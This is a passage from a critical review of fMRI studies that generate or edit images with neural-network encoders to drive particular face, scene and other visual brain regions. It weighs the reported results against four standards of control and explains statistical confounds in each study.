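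The table gives differences in response, measured in standard deviations over all images. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Face region | Own generated images minus group ones | Own generated images minus other people's | Own generated images minus own photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.016 | 0.019 | −0.020 |
| FFA1, the target | −0.002 | 0.074 | −0.045 |
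| FFA2 | 0.076 | 0.112* | −0.077* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.214* | 0.179* | −0.005 |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.122 | 0.134* | 0.103* |

According to the abstract, personalized generated images produced higher responses than those from the group model or from other people's models. The table doesn't support this for FFA1, the region the team made the images for. The clear gains were in areas further along the face-processing pathway. Personalizing the choice of photographs didn't significantly increase responses in any of the five regions, and in the anterior temporal area the group's photographs did better. This fits VWAM's Experiment 3, in which images from other people's data worked about as well as personal ones.

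In the anterior temporal face area, generated images produced stronger responses than photographs in both scans. This doesn't clearly meet the third standard, because the team had chosen both kinds of image for FFA1, and photographs selected for the anterior temporal area might have produced a stronger response. The team suggests that strange faces may require more attention or more effort to recognize, in which case the advantage would come from the images' novelty rather than from a closer match to the area's selectivity.

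The statistical analysis has a different weakness from VWAM's. It accounts for variation between participants but not between individual images, so, as the team notes, the results may not extend to new images. Treating both people and images as samples would make the analysis stronger, although six people would still be a small group.

### Why encoder accuracy seemed to matter

The NeuroGen team also found that control was better where the group encoder was more accurate. They measured control for each participant and region as the difference, in standard deviations, between responses to maximal and average images. Its correlations with the encoder's accuracy were generally moderate to high. The two measures are not independent, so these correlations don't by themselves confirm that a better encoder makes better images.

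Consider only two equal groups of images, with a high prediction for everything in one group and a low prediction for everything in the other. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is then

r = d / √(d² + 4),

where d is again the difference between the groups in standard deviations. If d is 0.5, r is 0.24, and if d is 1, r is 0.45. A larger difference between the groups automatically makes the encoder look more accurate. The team measured accuracy on images from the same scan, including those for other regions, so the overlap is only partial. Measuring accuracy on a separate set of photographs would show how well it predicts control. Differences in scan quality would still matter, because noise reduces both numbers.

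### Why the monkey results may not carry over

Bashivan and colleagues made images that drove V4 responses above those to natural images. NeuroGen did not achieve this in its human target regions, and neither did the NeuroVolve scan of the amygdala. The NeuroGen team suggests that this is partly because their method lacked live feedback, which XDream uses in monkeys. But Bashivan and colleagues also made their images with a fixed model, so images can evoke stronger responses than natural ones without live feedback.

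Pooling is another possible explanation. A voxel might contain two equally large groups of neurons. If a good photograph activates both groups at 1.0, the voxel's response is 1.0. An image optimized for the first group might raise it to 1.4 but activate the second at only 0.5, for an average of 0.95. Even if both groups respond most strongly to images far outside the range of photographs, there may be no single image that activates the whole voxel more than a good photograph does.

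The choice of generator may also have limited the human result. The team set BigGAN-deep to favour realism over variety, to keep its images close to those used to train the encoder. This left less room to find an image that drives a stronger response than any photograph.

### Separating regions with similar preferences

FFA and RSC have such different preferences that even a crude image can separate them. In Experiment 4 of the dissertation, which the paper does not include, Shinkle tried the harder task of separating OFA from FFA, both face areas, and OPA from PPA, both scene areas. The procedure modified natural photographs instead of starting from grey. For each pair, Shinkle made some edits to raise one region's response and others to increase the difference between the two regions, in either direction.

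The difference is harder to optimize because subtraction removes most of what the encoder knows about similar regions. Let w₁ and w₂ be the true weight vectors of two regions, each of length 1, and ρ the cosine of the angle between them. The length of their difference is

|w₁ − w₂| = √(2 − 2ρ).

The true difference between the two vectors has length 1.26 for dissimilar regions with ρ = 0.2, but only 0.45 for similar regions with ρ = 0.9. If each fitted vector also contains an independent error of length 0.3, and the two errors are at right angles, the error in the difference has length 0.42 in both cases. The true difference is then three times as large as the error for the dissimilar regions, but barely larger than it for the similar ones. An edit optimized for the difference between OPA and PPA could therefore follow mostly noise, even if the encoder predicts both regions well.

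Shinkle measured how much each edit changed a region's response compared with the original photograph. The tests had 9 degrees of freedom, which implies ten photographs per condition, and the results cover two participants. Edits aimed at OPA significantly raised its response in both participants, while edits aimed at PPA significantly raised PPA's response in only one.

These single-region results meet the first standard, since each edited picture had to improve on its source photograph, but they don't meet the fourth. If an edit for OPA raises OPA by 0.4 and PPA by 0.5, it has driven OPA without separating it from PPA. Even a general increase in contrast could raise both. Shinkle therefore counts the OPA-minus-PPA edits as successful if they change OPA significantly more than PPA, and the reverse for the PPA-minus-OPA edits. The same rule applies to OFA and FFA.

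According to the dissertation's introduction, images optimized for a region sometimes fail to drive it. The abstract claims robust control of targeted regions but more cautiously describes the attempt to push the method to its limits as revealing both strengths and challenges.

| Standard | Evidence in monkeys | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Above baseline | Met by Bashivan and colleagues | Met by NeuroGen, by NeuroVolve's images for raising the amygdala's response, and by Shinkle's edits for OPA in two people and PPA in one |
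| Above images for other regions | Population control is a stricter version of this test | Met by VWAM for FFA in both experiments, and for V3, EBA and RSC in some tests |
| Above the best natural images | Met by Bashivan and colleagues, and by XDream against a large set of natural images | Not met by NeuroGen or NeuroVolve in their target regions, and not tested in VWAM Experiments 2 and 3 |
| Separation of similar regions | Partly met by Bashivan and colleagues | Attempted in Shinkle's Experiment 4, where raising a single region is not sufficient |

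### Images that separate the layers of a network

Researchers can also optimize images to produce different patterns of brain activity, without trying to make any region respond strongly. Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* to find out which parts of the brain correspond to which layers of Inception V1. This is hard to do with natural images because two pictures that produce similar activations in one layer usually do so in the next. A brain area that resembles one layer will therefore also resemble the layers next to it.

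For each of 12 layers, they calculated how similar the activation patterns were for every pair of images in a set of 16. This gives 120 similarities per layer. They then changed the pixels of all 16 images together to minimize

Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ²,

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the lists of similarities for layers i and j. Squaring penalizes negative correlations as well as positive ones.

Three images form three pairs. If the pairs' similarities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 in one layer and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 in another, the two lists have a correlation of zero, so the similarities in one layer don't linearly predict those in the other. Peng and colleagues wanted the correlations between all 12 layers to be as close to zero as possible.

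Ordinary activation maximization first ran for 28,800 steps, turning noise into colourful patterns that activated channels in the network. Another 1,800 steps reduced the correlations between layers. Thirty people then saw each of the 16 finished images up to 40 times in the scanner.

For each small cube of brain tissue, Peng and colleagues measured how similar the activity patterns were for every pair of images. They used data from all but one participant to fit the relation between these similarities and those in a network layer, then tested it on the remaining participant. Most layers matched a limited area of cortex, and the areas for different layers overlapped less than when the images were natural photographs.

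Differences between the experiments might explain part of the improvement. The natural photographs came from NSD, which used a stronger scanner, tested eight people and showed each image at most three times. Peng and colleagues measured overlap as the share of one layer's significant voxels that were also significant for another. Two unrelated maps will overlap by about 10% on average if the second covers 10% of the cortex under study, and by about 30% if it covers 30%. Smaller maps therefore tend to overlap less, even if the match between layers and brain areas is no more precise.

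The study does not test any of the four standards. It compares patterns using correlations, which do not change if every voxel in an area responds twice as strongly. It is still relevant to VWAM, whose regression has to divide weight among layers that respond similarly to natural films. Adding images like these to the training data could help determine which layer's features a voxel follows, and might make the weights used to optimize images more reliable.

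Peng and colleagues also devised a version for existing scans of brain responses to natural photographs. Before comparing a brain area with one layer, it uses regression to remove everything the other 11 layers can explain, so that what remains can be matched only to information unique to that layer. They report precision comparable to that of the synthesized images, so mapping layers may not always require a new scan.

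### Comparing predictions with earlier measurements

Grosbard and colleagues (2026) used existing measured responses instead of running a new scan. They used a text-to-image model to generate new pictures from their descriptions of what drove a voxel's response to a photograph. They then compared the encoder's prediction for each new picture with people's measured response to the original photograph. Errors were smaller for pictures based on the parts of the representation that contributed most to the encoder's prediction than for pictures based on random parts or those that contributed least.

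This test uses a measured response to the photograph but only a predicted response to its replacement. If the voxel responds to a person skiing but the encoder relies on snow to predict that response, a generated picture of an empty snowy slope could receive almost the same prediction as the original. The error would be small even though the picture lacked the skier that drove the voxel. Showing both pictures to people in a scanner would reveal the mistake, because the measured response to the empty slope should be lower.
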